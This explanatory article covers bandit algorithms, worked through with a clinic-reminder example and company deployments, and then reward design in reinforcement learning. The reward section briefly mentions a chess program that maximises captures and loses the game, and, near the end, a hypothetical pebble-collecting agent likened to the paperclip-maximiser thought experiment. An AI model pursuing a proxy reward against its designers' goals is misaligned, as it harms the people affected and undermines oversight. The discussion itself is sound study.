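# Bandits and reinforcement learning in policy and product decisions

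## What bandit and reinforcement learning problems are

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a number that measures how well that option did. It starts with no information about which option does best on average. Reinforcement learning covers the wider class of problems in which a choice may also change the situations that follow it; bandits are the case in which it does not. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. Public bodies, charities and companies use these methods to choose messages, search results, prices, and people to call or audit.

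All of these systems repeat the same loop of observing, acting, receiving a reward and updating. Each option is an *arm*, or action. The *reward* is the number recorded after an action, and the algorithm tries to maximize its total or average. The *policy* is the rule that turns the information available at each step into a choice of arm, or into a probability for each arm. (Government policy is called "public policy" here.) Some systems also observe features of the person or situation, called the *context*, before choosing an arm.

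### Three reminder texts

Suppose a clinic wants patients to book an overdue check-up and has drafted three reminder texts. Each text is an arm. The reward is 1 if the patient books within a week and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward is its response rate. The true rates, which the clinic does not know, are 10%, 12% and 15%. The clinic splits 3,000 patients equally among the texts.

| Text | True response rate | Patients | Expected bookings | Shortfall against text C |
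|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 30 |
| C | 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 370 | 80 |

Had everyone received text C, the clinic could have expected 450 bookings. The gap of 80 is the *in-sample regret*: the reward lost during learning, compared with always choosing the best arm. In symbols, with $\mu(a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of those averages, and $a_t$ for the arm chosen in round $t$ of $T$,

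$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t) = 0.15 \times 3000 - 370 = 80.$$

Some writers divide by the number of participants, which here gives a loss of about 2.7 bookings per hundred patients.

The formula uses true averages, so luck does not affect regret. If the equal split happened to produce 400 bookings, its regret would still be 80. The clinic cannot calculate its own regret while the system runs, because it would need the rates it is trying to learn. Researchers use regret to compare algorithms in proofs and simulations. Regret is also measured only against the arms on the list. A clinic that sent text C to everybody would have zero regret even if a fourth text that nobody had thought of would have had a 30% booking rate.

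### Seeing only the chosen arm

Each patient gets one text, so the records can't show whether a patient who ignored text A would have booked after text C. Slivkins calls this *bandit feedback* and contrasts it with problems that give more information. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others did that day. A shop learns about some of the prices it didn't charge, because a customer who buys at one price would presumably also have bought at any lower one.

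Because the other results stay hidden, the algorithm has to use some of its choices to learn how well each arm works. Text C, the best of the three, has about a one in five chance of getting no bookings from its first ten recipients ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$). A rule that always sends whichever text looks best so far could then stop sending C and never get the results that would correct the mistake. Choosing an arm to learn about it is called *exploration*, and choosing the arm that looks best so far is called *exploitation*. Bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they divide their choices between the two.

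This separates a bandit from ordinary supervised prediction, in which a model learns from past examples that each include the right answer. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts the passive learner, which takes its data as given, with the bandit learner, whose own decisions determine which rewards it observes. If the clinic had sent text A to everyone for a year, a model trained on the records might predict very well who books after text A, but it would have no basis for predicting who books after text C, however many patients the records covered.

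*Bandits for Recommender Systems* (Yan, 2022) describes a feedback loop in recommenders that promote whatever drew engagement before. Items they don't show get no clicks, and the lack of clicks keeps those items hidden. Yan also reports a comparison from Twitter's work on choosing advertisements. A policy that always took the top prediction scored better on a standard test of predictive accuracy than policies that explored, but it had a lower click-through rate. The accuracy test used logs shaped by an earlier system, so it rewarded agreement with that system's choices. The data come from one company, but this mechanism is fairly general.

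A fixed A/B test explores by assigning people to the options at random, in shares set beforehand. The results change nothing until the test is over, when the organisation usually adopts the winner. Slivkins analyses this procedure as a simple bandit algorithm called "explore-first", which tries each arm a set number of times and then plays the one with the best average for all remaining rounds. Say the clinic has 30,000 patients and tests on the first 3,000, with 1,000 patients per text. The test itself loses 80 expected bookings. Roughly one time in forty, B will come out ahead of C by chance. The remaining 27,000 patients will then receive the weaker text, which loses another 810 expected bookings.

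A bandit would start moving patients towards C partway through the 3,000, as the evidence came in. The clinic would get more bookings from the patients in the experiment but learn less about how far A and B fall short. Whether this is better than an equal split depends on what the experiment is for. In *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, Kasy and Sautmann (2021) point out that researchers design the standard trial to estimate an effect and test whether it differs from zero, whereas bandit algorithms aim at good outcomes for the participants. They add a third aim, picking the best option for everyone who comes after the experiment, and measure it by policy regret, the loss per person from adopting an inferior option. A clinic that has to justify its choice of text to its funders may well want the equal split, accepting a regret of 80 to get a cleaner estimate.

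### Thompson's treatments and Robbins's coins

The idea of letting early results influence later assignments is almost as old as the randomised experiment. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, came to it through research planning in Yale's pathology department. A small sample is a poor basis for a scientific argument, but Thompson saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that must be taken before more arrive.

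Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the proposal for two rival medical treatments. Thompson suggested giving each treatment a share of patients equal to the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is the better one, rather than making no distinction between them up to a certain point and then rejecting one entirely. If that probability is 0.8 for the first treatment, it gets 80% of patients. The chance that a patient gets the first treatment and it is actually the worse one is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the opposite error is also 0.16. Thompson chose the rule because it makes these two risks equal. Their sum is 0.32, whereas giving everyone the first treatment would minimize the total risk at 0.20. The extra 0.12 comes from still giving the second treatment to 20% of patients, which provides more evidence about it.

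Thompson tested the rule with ball bearings shuffled in a bent cardboard lid, which saved a lot of calculation. He did four runs of 40 simulated patients each, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time. The treatment that always failed went to between 5 and 9 patients per run, compared with 20 under an equal split. When the failure rates were 75% and 50%, the worse treatment went to 23 of 100 patients in one run and 14 in another.

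The modern statement of the problem is usually credited to Robbins's *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). A player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, and earns a dollar for every head. The player only has to decide which coin to toss next, with nothing to estimate or test at the end. Robbins scored each rule by the loss per toss that comes from not knowing which coin is better, an early form of regret. One simple rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, it loses at most 17.2 cents per toss, compared with as much as 50 cents for picking a coin at random and sticking to it. Robbins then described a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero for any pair of coins. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, but returns to each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times.

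The stay-or-switch rule would help the clinic very little. Most messages get no response, so the rule would switch texts almost every time. Used on texts A and C, it would settle at a response rate of about 12.6%, compared with 12.5% for plain alternation and 15% for text C alone. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits Robbins with creating this area of research, which seems slightly unfair to Thompson, whose first paper came 19 years earlier.

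### Adding context

So far the clinic has looked for one best text. Now suppose it knows which patients have visited in the past two years, and that half of the 3,000 have. The overall response rates are the same as before, but the two groups respond differently.

| Text | Recent visitors | Lapsed patients | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| B | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| C | 18% | 12% | 15% |

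Sending C to recent visitors and B to lapsed patients yields 540 expected bookings, 90 more than sending C to everyone. Choosing the text by patient group makes this a *contextual bandit*, where the goal is to find the best policy from contexts to arms. Regret is now measured against that policy instead of the best single arm, so a clinic that sends only text C has a regret of 90 rather than zero. Personalisation also needs more data, since the clinic must learn six rates instead of three, each from half as many patients.

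Li (2023), in *Between the Theory & Practice of Contextual Bandits in Recommender Systems*, calls contextual bandits the most widely deployed form of reinforcement learning and lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, Netflix and Spotify among the companies that use them daily. In these applications, the context may include a query, a device, a location or a purchase history. The reward may be a click, a subscription, minutes of listening, revenue, or satisfaction estimated from behaviour.

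### When an action changes what comes next

A bandit model assumes that a choice does not affect later situations. Li acknowledges that the model's simplifying assumptions almost never hold in practice, though they are good enough in many applications. Earlier medical treatments change how a patient responds to the next one, and people react differently to a message they have seen five times. When such effects are large, the model needs a *state*, a description of the situation on which the next reward and the next situation depend.

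Let the clinic now text the same patients every week, asking for a blood pressure reading. A patient is in one of two states, still reading the texts or having muted the number, and muting is permanent. Text C gets a reply from 15% of readers, but 10% of its readers mute the number afterwards. Text B gets 12%, and only 1% mute. These muting rates are *transition probabilities*, the chance of each next state given the present state and the action:

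$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a).$$

A single week's reward no longer settles which text is better, so the objective becomes the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reply one week later counts for 0.9 of a reply now, and a reply two weeks later for 0.81. The *value of an action* is then the return to expect from taking that action in a given state and following a given policy $\pi$ from then on:

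$$q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, sending B every week to a patient who still reads the texts is worth about 1.10 discounted replies, compared with 1.04 for sending C once and B from then on, and 0.79 for sending C every week. But a bandit that counts each week's replies would settle on C, because C gets more replies than B every week among patients who are still reading. After ten weeks of C, about 35% of patients would still be reading, compared with 90% after ten weeks of B.

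The answer also depends on the discount rate, which someone has to choose. Below about 0.74, text C becomes the better weekly choice, even if patients behave exactly as before. Adding states doesn't help if they leave out relevant information. For example, a clinic usually can't tell a patient who muted the number from one who is busy, and neither can an algorithm whose only data are replies. When the state includes the relevant information, methods such as Q-learning can estimate the values of actions from experience.

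### The parties to a deployment

These formulas don't specify where the reward comes from. Every deployment has someone who sets the reward, someone who runs the system, and people the system acts on. In the clinic example, a health authority might decide that a booking counts as 1, and a software contractor might run the messaging that goes to patients. Sometimes one organisation fills the first two roles, as when a shop runs its own pricing system.

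Even in the standard textbook examples, how closely the reward matches the interests of the people affected varies widely. In the medical trials that first motivated bandits, Slivkins lists the reward as the patient's health outcome, so a higher reward is normally good for the patient too. In advertising the reward is revenue, and in pricing it is the price paid if the customer buys, so the seller's reward is the customer's expense. The 80 lost bookings in the clinic's experiment are by definition a loss to the health authority, but they are a loss to the patients only if the check-up would have done them some good. A patient who books just to stop the messages still counts as 1, the same as any other patient who books.

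## How the algorithms balance learning and earning

Once someone has defined the reward, a bandit algorithm still needs a method for determining how often to choose an arm that doesn't currently look best. The clinic may get stuck on text A if the algorithm does this too rarely, and it loses bookings it already knew how to get if the algorithm does it too often. The three standard methods are epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling.

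### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy needs two counts per text, the number of patients who received it and the number who booked. For each new patient, the algorithm picks one of the texts at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it sends the text with the best response rate so far. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 90 patients in 100 get the text with the best rate, and the other ten get A, B or C with equal chances.

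Suppose C has taken the lead for good. A and B each still go to one patient in 30, so the expected loss per patient is

$$0.1 \times \frac{0.05 + 0.03 + 0}{3} \approx 0.0027.$$

That makes 8 lost bookings after 3,000 patients, 80 after 30,000 and 800 after 300,000. Regret grows in proportion to the number of patients because the share used for exploration never shrinks, even after a hundred thousand results have left no doubt that C is best.

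One fix is to let $\varepsilon$ fall over time. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ counts the patients so far, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. But their schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and the clinic doesn't know that gap. Even if it knew the gap was three percentage points, a schedule with enough exploration for their simplest guarantee to hold would assign roughly the first 16,700 patients purely at random. In their simulations, a version tuned by hand to each problem nearly always performed best, but performance fell quickly when the tuning was poor.

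Epsilon-greedy also ignores what it has learned when it explores. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three arms with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. Epsilon-greedy tries the second and third arms equally often, even though the second has practically no chance of being the best and the third might well be.

### Upper confidence bounds

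An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus is larger for arms with fewer tries. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, the clinic sends each text once and from then on always sends the text with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_a = \hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the text's response rate so far, $n_a$ is the number of patients who have received it, and $t$ is the total number of patients so far. After 300 patients, the calculation might look like this.

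| Text | Patients | Bookings | Response rate | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.478 | 0.578 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| C | 200 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.239 | 0.389 |

The next patient gets B, although C has the best record. The bonus is the width of a confidence interval, so the index is roughly the highest response rate consistent with the data. Giving B again will either show that it is good or shrink its bonus.

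On these numbers, UCB1 explores far too much. The bonuses are 24 to 48 percentage points, while the texts differ by only 3 to 5. If the response rates held steady, about 200 more patients would get A or B before anyone got C again. By a rough calculation, UCB1 would lose about 60 bookings over 3,000 patients, compared with 80 for the equal split. The bonuses are this large because the formula has to work for any reward between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues also tried a tuned version that accounts for how much the rewards vary, which would cut the bonuses here to about 17 and 8 points. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

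They did prove one for UCB1, and it holds after any number of rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le 8 \sum_{a:\,\mu(a)<\mu^*} \frac{\ln T}{\mu^* - \mu(a)} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right) \sum_a \left(\mu^* - \mu(a)\right).$$

For the clinic's 3,000 patients, this guarantees a loss of no more than about 3,400 bookings, but sending everyone the worst text would lose only 150. The theorem is useful for showing that the curve flattens over time, but it gives almost no information about a trial of this size.

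### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each text's response rate. For rewards of 0 or 1, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), which has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and gets narrower as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow. The usual starting point, or *prior*, is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule then updates the distribution by adding 1 to $\alpha$ for each booking and 1 to $\beta$ for each patient who doesn't book.

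Suppose the clinic is comparing only B and C, and B has had 12 bookings from 100 patients and C has had 15 from 100. Their distributions are now Beta(13, 89) and Beta(16, 86). For the next patient, the algorithm draws one plausible booking rate from each distribution and sends the text with the higher draw. If it draws 14% for B and 13% for C, the patient gets B. But C has the higher draw about 73% of the time, which is also the probability, given the data, that C is the better text. So C gets about 73% of the next assignments. Thompson proposed this rule in 1933: assign each option as often as it is likely to be the best. The random draws do this without anyone having to calculate the probability.

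If the next 100 patients respond at the expected rates, C's share rises to about 76%. With 120 and 150 bookings from 1,000 patients each, it would be about 97.5%. Exploration fades as the evidence builds up, and nobody has to set a schedule. In the three-arm example from Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling would choose the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so nearly all the exploring goes to the arm with only five tries. (Exploration sampling, Kasy and Sautmann's variant for experiments that end in a choice of public policy, moves some participants from the leader back to its close rivals.)

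### The logarithmic limit

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can keep regret from growing at least logarithmically, if it is to do well whatever the true rates are. In the form that *Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* gives,

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\mu(a)<\mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu(a)}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu(a)\,\|\,\mu^*)}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish one response rate from another. For bookings it is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. Text A contributes 4.6 to the sum and text B contributes 8.0. B contributes more, even though each patient who gets it loses the clinic fewer bookings on average than one who gets A, because 12% is so close to 15% that the algorithm needs many more patients to tell them apart.

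The total for the clinic is about $12.6 \ln T$. In the long run, each tenfold increase in the number of patients means losing at least another 29 bookings or so, whereas under an equal split the whole loss would grow tenfold. *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) notes that Thompson sampling matches this limit asymptotically. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives a guarantee that the loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ for $K$ arms, even in the hardest case, where the arms are almost impossible to tell apart in the time available.

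The theorem only describes what happens as $T$ grows without end, so its limit doesn't predict how many bookings will be lost with 3,000 patients. At $T = 3{,}000$ the formula gives 101 lost bookings, more than the 80 that an equal split loses. The theorem also leaves out rules that suit a single problem, such as "always send C", which has zero regret here but would do terribly elsewhere.

The theorem also concerns average regret, which can hide rare disasters. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) showed that algorithms tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins rate necessarily have a very heavy tail of bad runs. An algorithm that explores so little will occasionally abandon the best arm after an unlucky start and take a very long time to return to it. Fan and Glynn also found that optimised UCB algorithms can do much worse than the theory suggests when its assumptions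 are even slightly wrong. Extra exploration makes bad runs less likely but somewhat increases average regret. That could be worthwhile for a clinic, which will run its campaign only once. A large platform faces a related problem when it compares two bandit algorithms. Meng, Chen and Gao (2026) point out in *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that a run over any number of users is still only one sample of an algorithm's performance, because each choice depends on everything before it.

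### LinUCB and the Yahoo test

With only two patient groups, the clinic could run a separate bandit for each. With age, distance, past visits and a dozen other features, nearly every patient would be a group of one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB to deal with this. It assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, $x^\top \theta_a$, and estimates the weights by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls the weights towards zero when data are scarce. The algorithm then chooses the arm with the highest

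$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad A_a = I + \sum x x^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the people who have already received that arm. The square root is large for people unlike those the arm has reached so far, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts.

If the only features are "recent visitor" and "lapsed patient", the bonus reduces to $\alpha/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients in that group who have had the text. Suppose 99 lapsed patients have had text B and 18 of them booked, while 24 have had text C and 3 booked. The estimates are 0.18 for B and 0.12 for C, and the bonuses are $\alpha/10$ and $\alpha/5$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the next lapsed patient gets B, because its estimate plus bonus is 0.23 and C's is 0.22. With $\alpha = 1$, the patient gets C, because the totals are 0.28 for B and 0.32 for C.

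Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from Yahoo's front page, where one panel highlighted a news story from a pool picked by human editors. In May 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories to a random slice of visitors and logged their clicks. The researchers replayed about 36 million of these events, and the algorithm under test chose a story for each. If its choice matched the story the visitor had seen, the event counted and the algorithm learned from it. Otherwise, the researchers discarded the event. Because the original choices were random, this method gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have performed live, provided visits are independent of one another. However, it discards much of the data. If the clinic replayed its 3,000 equally split patients this way, only about 1,000 would count towards any one policy.

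The researchers split the traffic into a learning part, where the algorithms explored, and a deployment part, which always got the story with the best current estimate. The table shows click rates as multiples of the rate for random stories.

| Method | Uses visitor features | Deployment | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.326 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.569 |
| Epsilon-greedy, linear model | Yes | 1.769 | 1.309 |
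| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 1.647 |

LinUCB is well known for its 12.5% gain over plain epsilon-greedy in deployment. Most of that gain came from the features, since epsilon-greedy with the same linear model gained 10.8%. The confidence bounds made a much bigger difference in the learning traffic, where LinUCB got about a quarter more clicks than epsilon-greedy with the same model. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a hybrid LinUCB that shared some weights across stories led by 20% in deployment.

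*The Bandit's Blind Spot* (Pires, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compared three contextual bandits on public recommendation datasets, using different summaries of each user's history. Changing the summary could improve results more than changing the bandit, and no summary was best in every case. Li's 2023 lecture notes that the linear model can predict a click probability of −1 or 100, and that its confidence intervals are also wrong when the model fits badly.

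### What production systems use

Companies' published accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe algorithms derived from Thompson sampling and LinUCB. Companies publish what worked, so these accounts are a poor guide to how often bandits fail.

The largest is Google's system for choosing the thumbnails of short videos, which Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*. Each of billions of videos has its own bandit, whose arms are a handful of frames from that video. The system uses Thompson sampling with Beta distributions, like the clinic's, and doesn't personalise. In a live test, it raised Google's measure of satisfied click-through by 1.72% compared with using a fixed frame from the middle of the video. Showing the candidate frames at random lowered the same measure by 0.86%, so the gain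 came from learning which frames worked rather than from variety alone.

In *Designing for the Next Click*, Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) explain how Target uses LinUCB to arrange product pages. The algorithm picks and orders seven of 18 recommendation panels, using features of the product and the shopper. The team preferred it to epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling because it is simple and easy to interpret, and it runs and learns quickly. In a test of almost two weeks, clicks rose by 4.9% on the website and 2.4% in the app. The test compared LinUCB with one fixed panel order used for every product, so it supports using a bandit but can't show that LinUCB was the right one.

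Other teams add exploration to models they already have. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) applies Thompson sampling only to the last layer of a neural network, so the same trained network can run with or without exploration. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a LinUCB system that chooses among five push messages but makes 10% of its choices at random. The team can use those random choices to replay alternative rewards, much as Li and colleagues replayed Yahoo's logs. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports that Dream11, a fantasy sports company, extended a contextual bandit to all its users from May 2025.

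### Late results and new arms

The textbook algorithms update after every reward, but the clinic has to wait a week to learn whether a patient booked. If it texts 500 patients a day, it will send 3,500 messages before the first day's results are complete. It also has to avoid counting patients it texted yesterday as failures because they haven't booked yet, since that would make new texts look worse than they are.

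UCB1 handles delayed results badly. Given the same data, it always makes the same choice, so in the state shown in the table above it would send B to all 3,500 patients. Programmers can reduce the problem by counting messages as soon as they go out, which shrinks the bonus. Thompson sampling keeps drawing at random, so its choices stay mixed even when no new results have arrived. Google's team chose it for this reason and never tested UCB live. Yan describes a Yahoo simulation in which UCB beat Thompson sampling when results were 10 minutes late but lost to it at 30 and 60 minutes. Target retrains LinUCB only once a day, but its data probably stay varied because its shoppers and products differ and each page shows seven panels at once.

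Delay makes the choice of prior much more important. Suppose the clinic adds a text D with the uniform prior, while C has a long record at 15%. A uniform draw exceeds 15% about 85% of the time, so D would get about 85% of patients until its first results arrived. If D's true rate were 5%, a week of this would lose roughly 300 bookings. Yan reports that the music service Deezer got better results with a pessimistic Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%. That prior would not work for the clinic, because D would beat C in only about one draw in ten million. The prior has to fit the setting's normal response rates.

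*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets designers choose how often a new arm should beat the current leader, say 10% of the time, and gives a formula for the prior that produces this rate. Roblox, the gaming platform, tested the method for 20 days on game thumbnails, where results reach the algorithm three to seven hours late. The share of views that went to losing thumbnails fell from 64.1% to 50.6%, and the rate at which views led to a proper play session rose by 0.19%. The old system wiped all its data whenever a developer added a thumbnail, so some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may come from keeping that data. A 3% setting found winners just as often as the 10% one. Roblox launched the 10% version partly because developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought their new thumbnails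 weren't getting a chance.

### Response rates that change

All the guarantees above assume that each text's response rate stays the same. Suppose C has had 1,500 bookings from 10,000 patients when its true rate drops to 8%, perhaps because people have grown tired of it. An algorithm that weights all its data equally would have to send C to another 7,500 patients before C's average fell to B's 12%, and those patients would make 300 fewer bookings than if they had been sent B.

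When success rates change over time, the common remedy is to drop old data or give it less weight. Roblox uses only the last seven days of data, Target retrains on a moving window, and Google's system gives recent rewards more weight. Because the algorithm learns mostly from recent data, its estimates stay uncertain. If the clinic texts 500 patients a week and keeps one week of data, an even split between B and C will typically give only about an 84% probability that C is better. The algorithm also has to keep exploring indefinitely, since an arm that was worse last month may be better now. Epsilon-greedy's constant exploration, which is wasteful when rates are fixed, makes more sense here. Restless bandits, with methods such as the Whittle index, model changes that follow a pattern, as when each patient moves between states whether or not anyone calls them.

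### When greedy choice is enough

A purely greedy algorithm always chooses the arm with the best current estimate. This is appealing when the arms are treatments or messages to people, because nobody gets an option the system currently rates worse. The usual objection is that an unlucky start can make the algorithm drop the best arm permanently, as could happen to text C.

When an algorithm uses context, differences between people can replace deliberate exploration. If text B looks best for some patients and text C for others, both keep producing data. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that greedy choice is asymptotically optimal with two arms, linear rewards and sufficiently varied contexts. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, when the contexts are diverse enough, greedy choice nearly matches the best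 regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

These conditions are quite demanding. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that greedy choice commonly fails in most bandit problems without context, and may succeed or fail in problems with it. Success seems to require both varied contexts and a model that uses data from one kind of person to predict how another will respond. The clinic has neither, since it has only two groups, with separate response rates. If B did badly with its first few lapsed patients, a greedy algorithm could settle on C for both groups, and no later result would show that B gets 18% of lapsed patients to book and C only 12%. The 2017 paper's compromise, Greedy-First, starts greedy, uses a statistical test to check whether every arm is still getting enough data, and begins to explore only if the test fails.

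## What a reward can and cannot express

Every algorithm described so far takes its reward as given. If the clinic counts bookings, then epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling all search for the text that gets the most bookings, and their guarantees apply only to bookings. Three things are easily confused here. The *reward signal* is the recorded number, such as the clinic's 1 for a booking. The *designers' goal* is what the health authority hoped to achieve by counting bookings, perhaps earlier treatment for high blood pressure. The *welfare of the people affected* is how the patients' lives go, including the morning's pay that some of them lose by coming in.

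*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the reward as the designers' way of communicating what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Designers can also create a mismatch between reward and goal when they reward something they can measure now instead of what matters later. Even a reward that matches the goal exactly can work against the people affected, as it can when a shop sets prices to raise its own revenue.

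### The reward hypothesis

The same chapter states the *reward hypothesis*, usually credited to Sutton, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, called a *scalar reward*, received at each step. The chapter defends this mostly by example. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and to escape from mazes by subtracting a point for every step they take inside.

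Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals fit. They begin with preferences instead of rewards. A designer compares possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and also lotteries between histories. A sum of scalar rewards can reproduce the designer's rankings if and only if those rankings satisfy five axioms, of which all but the last come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

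- *Completeness*: the designer can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
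- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same opening step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The value of a history that opens with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the discounted return from the clinic's weekly texts, except that the discount can differ from one step to the next.

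Completeness requires a designer to have a view on how any two outcomes compare, even if that view is indifference. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can always rank values like justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals whose parts all fit on one scale. A health authority that can't tell how many bookings would make up for one leaked medical record has to invent a number before it can write down a reward.

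The fifth axiom rules out some quite ordinary ideas about fairness. Suppose the clinic wants to treat two patients alike. It doesn't mind whether both get text A or both get text B, but it objects to a mixture. Let $r_1(A)$ be the reward for sending text A to patient 1, and so on. Then

$$[r_1(A)+r_2(A)] + [r_1(B)+r_2(B)] = [r_1(A)+r_2(B)] + [r_1(B)+r_2(A)].$$

The two equal treatments on the left always have the same combined score as the two mixtures on the right, so they can't both score higher than both mixtures. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by any *Markov reward*, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their example is "always move the same direction" on a grid. The clinic can get around the problem by adding patient 1's text to the state, so that the reward can depend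 on it, and rewarding a match.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either builds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small simulated environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A health authority that copies one clinic's reward to another therefore risks using a reward that doesn't work there, even if the goal is identical.

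Using several reward signals at once increases expressiveness. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several signals together can single out any chosen set of deterministic policies. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this requires giving up at least one of the axioms.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim, which they distinguish from the reward hypothesis. They propose that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence may all arise because they help an agent maximise some reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. Silver and colleagues suggest that almost any reward might be enough. They imagine an agent that gets one point for each round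 pebble it collects and ends up inventing tools, persuading people to help and perhaps founding a pebble-collecting corporation. They also argue that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the single number is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They agree that scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue that a weighted sum can't reach every reasonable compromise, and that no scalar can represent certain strict priorities, such as putting safety ahead of any gain in speed. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change,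 whereas one trained only on the total must relearn. They think the pebble collector is a lot like the superintelligent machine in the thought experiment that sacrifices everything to make paperclips.

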